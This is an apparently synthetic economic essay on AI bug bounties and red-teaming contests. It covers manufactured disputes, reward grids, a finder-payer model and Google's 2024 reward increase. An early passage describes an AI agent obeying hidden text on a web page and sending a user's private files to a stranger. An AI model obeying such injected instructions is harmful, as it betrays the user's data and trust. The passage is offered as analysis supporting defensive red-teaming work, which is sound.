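# Whether Paying for Discovered Flaws Invites Manufactured Disputes in AI Red Teaming

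## How paid flaw-finding works and where disputes arise

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each accepted report of a flaw in a product. Software companies developed bounties to find security holes. Google opened its programme in 2010. In 2025 it paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI developers have adopted bounties for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can learn how it fails. Companies also red-team with their own staff. When they pay outsiders, they use either a bounty or a red-teaming contest, a time-limited event in which people compete for prizes by making an AI system fail.

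Under both arrangements, the person who submits a report (the finder) is paid only after an adjudicator decides that the claimed failure is real, serious and new. The finder wants the claim accepted. The organisation that funds the reward (the payer) wants to learn about real failures but also has reasons to reject claims, and it is often the adjudicator. This leaves room for manufactured disputes, which are disagreements that exist because someone gains from them.

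"Flaw" here means behaviour outside the stated intent and scope of an AI system's design. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines the word more widely, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under the wider definition, a finder can claim a breach of an unwritten policy.

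### One report, from discovery to appeal

Suppose a finder watches an AI agent, a model that browses the web and acts for its user, open a page with hidden text and then send the user's private files to a stranger. The hidden text worked as an instruction, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

After seeing a flaw once, the finder moves on to validation, which means checking that the flaw is real before reporting it. The finder alone decides how much checking to do. For hijacked agents, OpenAI (2026) requires behaviour that is reproducible at least 50% of the time, so a careful finder would repeat the attack from a clean start and count how often it works. A rival may report the same flaw in the meantime, and Anthropic, whose public rules date from May 2026, pays only for the first report of a given flaw, provided that its staff can fully reproduce it. This gives the finder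 a reason to file early, although the payer benefits when the finder waits and checks. Anthropic counters this incentive by requiring a working proof of concept, a demonstration that triggers the flaw.

The finder also chooses how many reports to submit. If an agent follows instructions hidden in web pages, PDFs and calendar invitations, that could count as three flaws or one. Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report but pays a single bounty for several that share an underlying issue. The finder is therefore paid more if the three have separate causes, while the payer saves money if they share one, and only the payer can inspect the system to find out.

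Incomplete report forms can lead to disputes. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7, in OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Developers told them that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location to fix a flaw, yet most forms include only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A payer can therefore test the wrong version, fail to reproduce the flaw, and reject a true report in good faith.

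Reports then go through triage, which first sorts them into valid, invalid, duplicate and out of scope. The term "invalid report" can also be used broadly to include out-of-scope reports, so that it covers any report of something that does not exist, has no real effect or lies outside the rules. The payer's staff, a platform, a panel or an AI model may do the sorting. At OpenAI, the safety and security teams share this work and may move a report from one programme to the other. The choice of programme affects the reward. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the top safety reward at $7,500, far below what OpenAI offers for the worst security bugs.

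Finders are least able to check a company's decision when it rejects their report as a duplicate. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before Google gave them a separate programme, ruled out payment for issues the company already knew about. Anthropic warns that if a repair already under way would fix a reported way around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, it will probably close the report as a duplicate. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically gives no award for flaw patterns for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". These exclusions make sense, since paying for a known problem buys little, but they rest on facts inside the company.

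If the report survives triage, someone grades its severity, the seriousness that usually sets the size of the reward. Microsoft publishes its grid. For code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own code, the amounts are:

| Report quality | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
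| Low | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

A finder with a well-written report earns $15,000 more if Microsoft raises the flaw's rating from Moderate to Important, and another $10,000 if it raises the rating to Critical. A poor report earns nothing extra for the move from Important to Critical. The grid therefore rewards both exaggerating a flaw's severity and documenting it carefully. How much a finder earns by exaggerating depends on how readily Microsoft's graders believe the claim.

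Payment follows, usually at the payer's discretion. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes three researchers who chained two flaws to reach OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and an internal code repository. They spent just under $3,000 on AI usage and received $6,500. That payment could seem low for a way into a company's code, or fair for two flaws that the company could then fix.

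A finder who disagrees with the verdict on a report may want to appeal, but Anthropic's rules don't describe a way to do so, and the company determines "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Microsoft reserves the same discretion to accept or reject reports. A finder can still write back and argue, which takes little more than time. A deposit that finders put up with a report or an appeal, and lose if it fails, would make failed claims cost money, but Anthropic's rules don't require one.

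### Pay per report and pay by prize

In a standing bounty, the payer owes money for every claim it accepts. In a contest with a fixed prize pool, the organiser pays the same total whoever wins, so it saves no money by rejecting a valid claim, though it may still prefer a short public list of failures. But if prizes depend on rank, each contestant gains financially when the adjudicator rejects a rival's entry.

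Several programmes mix bounties and contests. Microsoft ran a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. The event had a leaderboard, but Microsoft paid per accepted report. It paid nothing for flaws rated Moderate, so a well-written code injection report earned $20,000 more if rated Important than if rated Moderate, instead of the usual $15,000 more. Google held an invitation-only event on its AI products in Tokyo in April 2025 and counted more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report filed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), by contrast, was called a bounty but run as a race, with the main reward of $25,000 offered only to the first person to succeed.

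### What AI developers pay for in late 2026

Most of the money goes to ordinary security bugs that would matter in any online product, such as ways to read another customer's data, take over an account or run code on a company's servers. OpenAI raised its rewards for these bugs in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical bug in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can lift the total to $172,000. The bonuses include a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting an award and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days. The $6,500 award was already public by September, too early to be topped up.

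Microsoft pays from $250 to $30,000 for flaws in its consumer Copilot. Google sorts its AI products into tiers, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed top rewards of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app, and $15,000 for the same attack in a standard product. Outstanding reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Anthropic's policy text specifies only two amounts, both discretionary payments of $100, one for reports that lead to a change in documentation and the other for flaws that third parties fix. These amounts are modest compared with those in the older security market, where Google offers up to $1.5 million for a complete takeover of the security chip in its Pixel phones, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up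 to $1.5 million*.

Rewards for making a model misbehave are rarer. The typical case is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) from its public bounty and provides an email address for reporting them instead. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, and Microsoft normally pays nothing for content problems. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs such complaints to each product's feedback button, because the button records the model version and context that safety staff need.

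OpenAI gave a different reason when it opened its first bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's view that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If a developer cannot tell when such a problem is fixed, it will also struggle to tell whether two reports describe the same problem and whether to pay for both.

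Developers who pay for jailbreaks define success narrowly. In 2025 Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past the model's safety measures across many topics. OpenAI's test left little room for dispute because a single prompt had to get answers to five preset biology questions, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned that challenge into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It may also pay smaller sums for "partial wins" at its discretion, which leaves more room for dispute. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which probably limits their ability to complain publicly.

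Misbehaviour that harms someone else, such as the hijacked agent in the example above, falls between the two kinds. OpenAI's safety bounty covers it, and so do parts of Google's and Microsoft's programmes. Microsoft's test is whether a prompt injection has a security impact on users other than the attacker, so a finder with a borderline case has a reason to describe harm to another user.

### Four kinds of manufactured claim, and the payer's version

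A finder can manufacture a claim in four ways:

- Invented: no flaw exists. A finder asks a chatbot to open a secret file on its server, the model makes up some plausible text, and the finder reports a leak.
- Inflated: a minor flaw goes in as a critical one, as when a finder coaxes a chatbot into rude language and files it as a danger to the public.
- Multiplied: one flaw arrives many times. A single jailbreak, translated into nine languages, becomes nine reports.
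- Prolonged: the finder contests a fair verdict because contesting is cheap. A developer rejects a jailbreak whose output anyone can find with a search engine, and the finder, with no new evidence, asks for three more reviews.

Developers can also act in bad faith to avoid paying for reports they know are good. They can call a report a duplicate of an internal ticket, grade it Low, fold it into another finding or leave it unanswered, and then fix the flaw. Outsiders can seldom prove this. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic does not answer emails about a jailbreak that still works. The allegation comes from one side, and silence could equally mean a backlog or a lost message. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, but that promise is in the rules of its security programme, which excludes jailbreaks.

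Bad faith is also hard to prove on the finder's side, because the same invalid report can result from lying, carelessness or honest disagreement with the payer. One finder might report the secret file that never existed knowing that the model made it up and hoping that nobody checks. Another might not have compared the text with anything, or might have passed along what an AI tool wrote; SecurityWeek describes organisations overwhelmed by AI-based reports. A third might have checked, got similar text twice, and sincerely concluded that the file was real. Anthropic may close false positives from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable", a label that doesn't record what the finder believed.

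Finders and payers can disagree in good faith about whether a flaw qualifies, because the rules can be read differently and test results vary by chance. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections fall outside Google's AI programme, while Longpre and colleagues counted three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as inside it. If specialists read the rules so differently, finders will too. Under a rule that an attack must succeed in at least 50% of ten tests, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass more than a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about a sixth of the time. A finder and a payer can therefore each run ten tests honestly and get opposite results.

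Carelessness makes it hard to judge whether incentives are at fault. A finder who skips validation because unchecked reports sometimes pay has not lied, but the reward has still produced a bad report, and the payer's staff spend as long on it as on a dishonest one. The figure programmes most often have is the confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports accepted as real flaws of the kind the programme pays for. If it falls from 20% to 10%, finders may have started lying or stopped checking, or the payer may have narrowed its scope or started rejecting good reports. Changing one rule while the others stay fixed narrows the possible causes. If the rate drops just after a payer raises its rewards, with scope and graders unchanged, a sudden rise in honest disagreement is an unlikely cause, but lying and carelessness remain as hard to tell apart as before.

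## Why it pays to report without checking

A finder who notices something odd can check it first or file a report straight away. Filing costs something, if only a few minutes. It pays on average when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the adjudicator accepts the report, b is the bounty and c is the cost of writing and submitting the report. With a bounty of $500 and a filing cost of $5, a 1% chance of acceptance is enough to cover the cost. A finder who files a hundred such reports and sees 98 of them fail still collects $1,000 for an outlay of $500.

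Real programmes accept far more than 1% of reports. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* says the security company has received 7,091 submissions since it opened its public bounty in December 2017 and paid for 1,343 of them, or 19%, at an average of about $447 each. That rate includes both careful and careless finders, so an unchecked report is probably less likely to be accepted. But if filing costs $5, the acceptance rate would have to be about seventeen times lower before filing stopped paying. Even at curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, the maintainer estimated that just under 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

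Language models have lowered c. The bounty platform Bugcrowd argues in *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* that anyone can now generate a realistic report for a few tokens, but checking whether it is correct has not become cheaper. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, a run that reads 200,000 tokens of code and writes a 4,000-token report costs $1.10.

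Checking earns the finder very little. Suppose a fifth of a finder's discoveries are real, the adjudicator always judges correctly, and checking one discovery costs k. If the bounty is b and filing a report costs c, filing everything unchecked earns 0.2 × b − c per discovery. Checking first and filing only the real ones earns 0.2 × (b − c) − k. The bounty income is the same either way, so checking saves only the cost of filing the false reports, which is 0.8 × c, or $4 per discovery when filing costs $5. A finder who values an hour at $50 should spend no more than about five minutes checking each one.

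Finders may prefer to report without checking even if one validated finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. GitHub's *Raising the bar* makes that comparison to urge them towards depth. At a $500 bounty, ten unchecked reports, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, bring in $250 on average, half as much as one certain acceptance. But the ten cost only $50 to file, and the certain one might take a week.

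Some people may file without caring about the bounty. Bugcrowd suspects security firms of sending it thin reports from multiple accounts to collect the verdicts as training data for their AI systems. If any verdict, good or bad, is worth more than c to the filer, filing is worthwhile even when p is zero.

### A model of the finder and the payer

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents an economic model of the choice to report without checking. Invalid reports were already common then, before language models, when finders who wanted to submit many reports used automated scanners. Bugcrowd had marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne, a rival platform, had reported 54% before it started trying to reduce the figure.

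In the model, a finder divides time between searching and checking, and a payer sets the bounty. The model uses these quantities:

- t is the time the finder spends searching, and v is the time spent checking.
- D(t) is the number of potential flaws the finder discovers. It rises with t, but each extra hour adds less than the one before.
- Φ is the share of those discoveries that are real flaws.
- I(v) is the number of discoveries the finder has validated, meaning shown to be either real or false. It also rises ever more slowly, because a sensible finder starts with the easy ones.
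- W is the value of a unit of the finder's time spent on something else.
- b is the bounty for a valid report, V is what a valid report is worth to the payer, and C is what it costs the payer to process any report, good or bad.

The finder files every discovery except those that checking has shown to be false. The reports therefore include Φ × I(v) confirmed flaws and D(t) − I(v) unchecked discoveries, of which a share Φ are real. This gives Φ × D(t) valid reports in total, however much the finder checks. The number of invalid reports is (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v)), which falls as the finder checks more.

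Each side's utility, its gains minus its costs, follows from these counts:

Finder's utility = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Payer's utility = (V − b) × Φ × D(t) − C × [Φ × D(t) + (1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v))]

The square brackets hold the total number of reports, since the payer has to process all of them.

Proposition 1 of the paper is that, without a rule against invalid reports, the finder spends no time on validation. The proof is short:

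1. The number of valid reports is Φ × D(t), which does not depend on v.
2. The finder's bounty income, b × Φ × D(t), therefore does not depend on v either.
3. Each unit of time spent checking costs the finder W.
4. Whatever the search time, then, any checking leaves the finder worse off, and the best choice is v = 0.

The finder still has to decide how long to search. One more unit of searching earns b × Φ × D′(t) on average, where D′(t) is the rate of new discoveries. The finder stops when these average earnings fall to W, and never starts if they are initially no higher than W.

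This can happen without anyone lying. The finder in the model reports only things that came up in a real search, doesn't know which of them are false, and discards any that turn out to be false. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons why HackerOne reviewers rejected reports. These included test credentials that open nothing important and public files that the finder mistook for secret ones. A finder could easily make either mistake in good faith.

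Zero checking is an extreme prediction, and some real finders do check, out of pride, for their reputation or because a programme demands proof. The old platform figures do not show how many. If nobody checked, the invalid share of reports would equal 1 − Φ, where Φ is the accuracy of the raw discoveries, but the platforms counted reports and could not observe Φ.

### The paper's example

Laszka and colleagues put numbers into the model, in arbitrary units of money and time. They set D(t) = ln(10t + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, with W = 1, V = 10 and C = 1. They also set Φ = 0.2, so four out of five discoveries are false.

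Discoveries arrive at the rate 10/(10t + 1). The finder stops searching when b × 0.2 × 10/(10t + 1) = 1, which gives 10t + 1 = 2b. Total discoveries are then ln(2b), and because the finder checks none of them, the payer's utility becomes

ln(2b) × [0.2 × (10 − b) − 1] = ln(2b) × (1 − 0.2b)

A higher bounty brings in more reports but leaves the payer less from each one. The payer does best with a bounty of about 2.07. The finder then spends 0.31 units of time searching and files 1.42 reports, about 0.28 valid and 1.14 invalid. The valid reports are worth 2.25 to the payer after bounties, and processing all the reports costs 1.42, leaving the payer a utility of about 0.83.

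The same formula gives the bounty below which nobody searches. At t = 0 discoveries arrive at a rate of 10, so searching is worthwhile only if b × 0.2 × 10 > 1, or b > 0.5. The paper gives this threshold as 0.31, which contradicts its formula. Since 0.31 is also the search time at the best bounty, the two numbers may have been mixed up.

The example sets I(v) = ln(20v + 1), so this finder checks quickly and could validate all 1.42 discoveries in 0.16 units of time. That would use up more than half of the finder's net gain of 0.27, but it would save the payer 1.14, about seven times what the finder would lose. Both could gain if the payer compensated the finder for checking, and one of the remedies Laszka and colleagues propose works roughly this way.

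### A faster but less accurate tool

Now suppose the finder gets an AI tool that searches ten times faster, but only 5% of what it finds is real. Laszka and colleagues did not consider this case, and the numbers are illustrative. D(t) becomes ln(100t + 1), Φ becomes 0.05, and the bounty stays at 2.07.

The finder now stops when 100t + 1 = 10.35, after only 0.09 units of time. The result is 2.34 reports, about 0.12 valid and 2.22 invalid. The payer gets fewer than half as many real flaws as before and almost twice as many false ones, and its utility falls from 0.83 to about −1.41.

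Changing speed and accuracy one at a time shows where the damage comes from. Only the first row of this table is the paper's own case:

| Search speed | Share of discoveries that are real | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Payer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0.28 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| Original | 5% | 0.002 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Ten times faster | 20% | 0.74 | 2.98 | 2.18 |
| Ten times faster | 5% | 0.12 | 2.22 | −1.41 |

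Speed alone helps the payer because valid reports more than double, even though invalid ones do too. Poor accuracy alone does almost no harm because the finder has little reason to start a slow search that rarely turns up anything real. The payer is harmed when searching takes so little effort that poor accuracy no longer deters the finder.

Adjusting the bounty doesn't help in the last case. A discovery with a 5% chance of being real is worth at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the payer, but costs 1 to process. The payer does best to offer so little that nobody searches, which amounts to closing the programme. In general, unchecked reports are worth receiving only if Φ, the chance that a discovery is real, is greater than C/(V − b), which is about 12.6% at a bounty of 2.07.

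The finder also gains less from the tool, a net 0.15 against 0.27 from the slower method, so a skilled finder who had to choose would keep the slower method. But someone who could find nothing before still gains from the tool, and a skilled finder with time to spare can use both. Bugcrowd names novices using AI agents as one of the main sources of its unverified reports.

Real tools vary widely in accuracy. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-based and traditional detectors on 24 open-source projects and modules and examined 6,442 of the resulting warnings. They judged 5,896 of them false, which leaves 8.5% real. But the most accurate tool for C and C++ code had only 9.09% false warnings, and the most accurate for Java had 31.82%. The share of real warnings is therefore far above the example's 12.6% threshold for a finder with the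 best tool, but below it for a finder who reports typical warnings.

The fast and accurate row of the table also has real counterparts. Pesoli and colleagues recount that Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with identifying 271 bugs in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's system combined low-effort searching with checking: it tested candidates and removed duplicates before engineers fixed them. Mozilla also had a reason to check, since its own staff would otherwise have had to deal with the false alarms.

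### What the model leaves out

The model assumes an honest finder, who never deliberately invents a flaw, and a payer who judges every report correctly and always pays. It leaves out severity, duplicates and appeals, and it assumes that a real flaw earns the same bounty whether or not the finder checked it.

That last assumption matters most for Proposition 1. Some programmes demand a working proof of concept or, like Microsoft, pay more for a well-documented report. Under such rules, checking can raise the finder's income, so some checking may be worth the effort. How much is worthwhile depends on whether the payer can tell real evidence from a convincing imitation. Sophos describes a report so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the problem before finding that the report was entirely fabricated.

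Mistakes by the adjudicator, however, discourage checking. If the adjudicator accepts some invalid reports, a false discovery might earn the bounty, so a finder who checks and discards it gives up possible income as well as the time spent checking. Making up flaws can also become profitable, because it involves no search costs. With the $500 bounty and $5 filing cost, invented reports pay if slightly more than one in a hundred is accepted.

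An AI adjudicator might let through many more invalid reports. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, then a leading model, to classify 1,989 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports as valid or invalid. It recognised only about 28% of the invalid ones. They gave it only text and no way to reproduce the reported flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, a programme that let such a judge approve payments on its own would make inventing flaws profitable.

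A payer can also cheat, by rejecting a real flaw and fixing it anyway. Suppose, extending the paper's example again, that the payer does this to a fifth of valid reports. Until finders notice, they search as much as before, and the payer's utility rises from 0.83 to 0.95. Once they expect it, they treat the bounty as a fifth smaller and search less, and the payer's utility drops to 0.80. Cheating therefore benefits the payer only until finders notice, and a finder who sees a single rejection usually can't tell whether it was fair. Finders who expect cheating still have no reason to check more.

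Duplicate reports give finders more reason to file early, since a rival may report the same flaw first. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a later model of bug bounties, examines policies for managing duplicates. Laszka and colleagues instead treat every valid report as new, so a finder in their model doesn't have to worry about rivals and can't collect several bounties for one flaw. Their model also leaves out appeals, so every rejection is final.

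Finally, the model gives every valid report the same fixed value and leaves out attackers. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) write in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that it comes closest to pricing the handling of reports, but that it omits the race between researchers and attackers to find severe bugs. If attackers are searching for the same flaws, a payer who discourages finders to save on processing may suffer more break-ins later.

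### How graded rewards encourage exaggeration

The model uses a single average bounty, so it also leaves out the motive to inflate severity that comes with severity-graded rewards. Finders tend to favour grading. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) found that when finders choose a programme, the table linking severity to reward matters to them almost as much as the money itself. Grading also helps the payer by drawing effort towards the flaws that could do the most damage.

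But it also rewards exaggeration, to a degree that depends on how graders respond. Take a well-written code injection report that deserves a Moderate rating, worth $5,000 on Microsoft's grid. If the finder describes it as Important, there is some chance q that the grader agrees and pays $20,000, and some chance r that the exaggeration costs the report its credibility and it earns nothing. Otherwise the grader corrects the rating and pays $5,000. The finder's average income is

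$5,000 + $15,000 × q − $5,000 × r

which is more than $5,000 whenever r is less than three times q. Exaggerating can therefore pay even if it is twice as likely to sink the report as to succeed. If graders simply correct inflated ratings without penalty, r is zero and the finder risks nothing by trying. At the bottom of the grid the finder has no payment to lose in any case, because Microsoft pays nothing for a flaw rated Low.

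For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review … Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) surveyed and interviewed open-source maintainers, most of whom had dealt with reports through the bounty platform huntr. One recalled that reports almost always arrived rated high severity, with finders choosing the maximum on every scale. This is one person's recollection, and some finders may have believed their ratings, since an outsider often can't see the safeguards that make a flaw less dangerous. The maintainers as a group ranked finders' focus on money or on CVEs, the public catalogue numbers that give a finder credit for a flaw, among their most serious difficulties.

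Graders also make mistakes in the payer's favour. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) considers a payer who sometimes wrongly downgrades severe flaws, though it sets the chance of this to zero in its main analysis. If the chance is one in five, the expected reward for a severe flaw falls by a fifth, which weakens the incentive to look for one. Honest finders who expect the payer to mark their reports down may also exaggerate the severity to compensate. A payer who expects inflated ratings has a reason to mark down every report, including accurate ones.

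## What higher rewards do to the number and quality of reports

In the mid-2010s, 34.5% of reports across Bugcrowd and 54% across HackerOne were invalid. HackerOne began limiting who could file reports and how often in 2015, and it credited those limits with cutting its invalid share to around 25%, according to Laszka and colleagues. All three figures are averages over many programmes with different rewards, so they don't show whether the better-paying programmes received worse reports.

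Newer figures come from single programmes and measure different things. Google opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024. *Vulnerability Reward Program*, thenote.app's summary of Google's review of that year, gives over 400 triaged reports and over 200 unique vulnerabilities for the new programme, or roughly one vulnerability for every two reports. Sophos has paid for 19% of its submissions, and curl's maintainer considered just under 5% of the 2025 reports legitimate. These programmes differ in their products, rules and definitions. For example, a second report of a real flaw isn't invalid by Laszka and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't add to Google's count of unique vulnerabilities. Duplicates make up 30–40% of bug bounty submissions, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022).

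The share of reports that are invalid also depends on who may file them. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) notes that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many finders as invitation-only ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. That is nearly three times as many invalid reports per finder.

### When more money should lower quality

In Laszka and colleagues' model, a higher bounty makes a finder search longer and file more reports, but the share of those reports that are valid stays at Φ, the accuracy of the finder's raw discoveries.

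The confirmed rate for the whole programme can still fall if the higher bounty attracts less accurate finders. With the numbers from the paper's example, a finder whose discoveries are real 20% of the time starts searching at a bounty of 0.5, and one whose discoveries are real only 5% of the time starts at 2. If a programme has one finder of each kind and triples its bounty from 2.07 to 6.21, valid reports nearly double, from 0.29 to 0.56, but invalid ones rise from 1.17 to 3.09, so the confirmed rate drops from about 20% to 15%.

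To see whether this happens in practice, one would need to count valid reports, invalid reports and the people who filed them, before and after a change in rewards.

### Google's July 2024 increase

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how higher rewards affect reports. The researchers worked at Google Research and had access to the company's internal records. Google's main bounty program had kept roughly the same rewards since 2013. In July 2024 the company raised the top payment from $31,337 to $101,010 but left payments for the least important targets unchanged.

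Google's reviewers label each flaw by the tier of its target and the severity of the attack. Tier 0 covers domains where a flaw could have global impact. Reviewers also label reports of exceptional quality "high merit." Because reviewers assign these labels, a finder can't raise them merely by making bolder claims.

The data cover January 2023 to December 2024 and include 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 finders. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used 367 vulnerabilities from two Google programmes whose reward tables did not change, one for abuse of Google products and one for open-source software. They removed duplicates, bugs with no security impact, and anything connected with grants or live events.

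| Accepted vulnerabilities | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, main programme | about 37 | about 50 | +35% | about +170% |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | +900% | +124% |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | +278% | +128% |
| Comparison programmes | 14.9 | 16.5 | +11% | +76% |

The first row follows from the study's totals and its estimate of how strongly finders responded. Average payments rose by 76% in programmes that had not changed their reward tables (last row), which complicates the comparison.

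The evidence for a rise in volume is weaker than the table suggests. The average increase was 12.9 vulnerabilities a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 22.0. But tests for a sudden jump in July and for a steeper trend afterwards were not statistically significant. This may be because flaws take weeks or months to find and the data end after six months, or because something other than the higher rewards caused the rise. Google launched the separate Cloud programme, with similar rewards and its own publicity, midway through those six months. When Wang and colleagues left out all Cloud flaws, which had been about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared. A large grant that drew top finders away from the main programme in December may have contributed to that result.

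The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit reports held up under the same check. The Tier 0 numbers are small, about 6 in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, but the tier's share of accepted flaws rose from about 1% to about 7%. High-merit reports rose from about 4% to about 12%. The share rated high or critical in severity rose by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The main change therefore seems to be that finders chose more valuable targets, rather than that they found more damaging attacks. Some of the shift might come from labelling, because Google also redrew the columns of its reward table in July 2024, and reviewers may have sorted targets slightly differently afterwards.

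The number of first-time filers did not rise significantly in 2024, but a small group of them, more than one or two outliers, were far more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. Established finders contributed no unusual share of the total, but they found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more high-merit reports than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of finder: incidental finders, who come across a flaw during other work and will report it for any reasonable sum, and professionals, who choose where to search based on what it pays. If so, higher rewards would mainly affect the professionals.

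This is the opposite of the dilution in the worked example, where the newcomers were less accurate. But the study counts only accepted vulnerabilities. Most newcomers to Google's programme never find one, and counting them doesn't show how many reports each filed. Suppose Google had accepted one report in five before July, or 37 out of 185 a month. If the 50 accepted each month afterwards came from 250 reports, the confirmed rate stayed at 20%, but if they came from 370, it fell to 13.5%. The published results fit both cases. Wang and colleagues leave analysis of the raw reports to future work.

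Wang and colleagues' later data, which run to September 2025, look less favourable. The total number of reports kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports tapered off, perhaps because finders had already reported the easier flaws. The number of new finders increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may have been a delayed response to the higher rewards, or that AI tools may have made it easier to start. We can't tell which is right from the comparison programmes, because Google added AI products to one of them in 2025 and reports there increased too.

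Payout totals don't show how rewards affect reporting either, because they leave out everyone who filed a report and earned nothing. Heise's *Google* gives totals of $11.8 million paid to 660 finders in 2024 and $17.1 million paid to 747 in 2025, so the average payout per successful finder rose from about $17,900 to $22,900. Google rarely publishes the change in total submissions, but it did for Android. Submissions fell by 8% in 2024 while critical and high-severity vulnerabilities rose by 2% (Google, 2025), which means about 11% more serious flaws per submission. Volume and quality can evidently move in opposite directions, though these figures don't isolate the effect of rewards.

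A payer can also change what it pays for. Google has since adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the kinds of report it finds most useful. Pesoli and colleagues see this as a response to AI tools that can easily suggest possible flaws without proving them, and they expect programmes increasingly to pay for evidence that saves them work.

### How strongly finders respond to price

Economists measure how strongly reports respond to rewards as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. For all accepted flaws in Google's main programme, the elasticity was 0.21, so doubling actual payments would produce about 20% more reports. It was 2.16 for high-merit reports and 7.24 for Tier 0 flaws, but the Tier 0 estimate is very uncertain because it is based on few reports, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4.

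Sridhar and Ng had found a similarly weak overall response to higher bounties on HackerOne. They used the platform's records from August 2014 to January 2020, with over 3,800 monthly observations and more than 50,000 valid reports. All the programmes had started as private ones and paid cash. They estimated how the number of valid reports in a month varied with the logarithm of the average bounty, allowing for a programme's age, how quickly it resolved reports and the number of new programmes on the platform. Some versions of the analysis also allowed for the company's industry, revenue and fame, and another allowed for any differences between programmes that did not change over time.

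Sridhar and Ng's main estimates imply that doubling the bounty adds roughly half a valid report a month. The median programme receives four a month, so the elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that finders are largely motivated by things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies.

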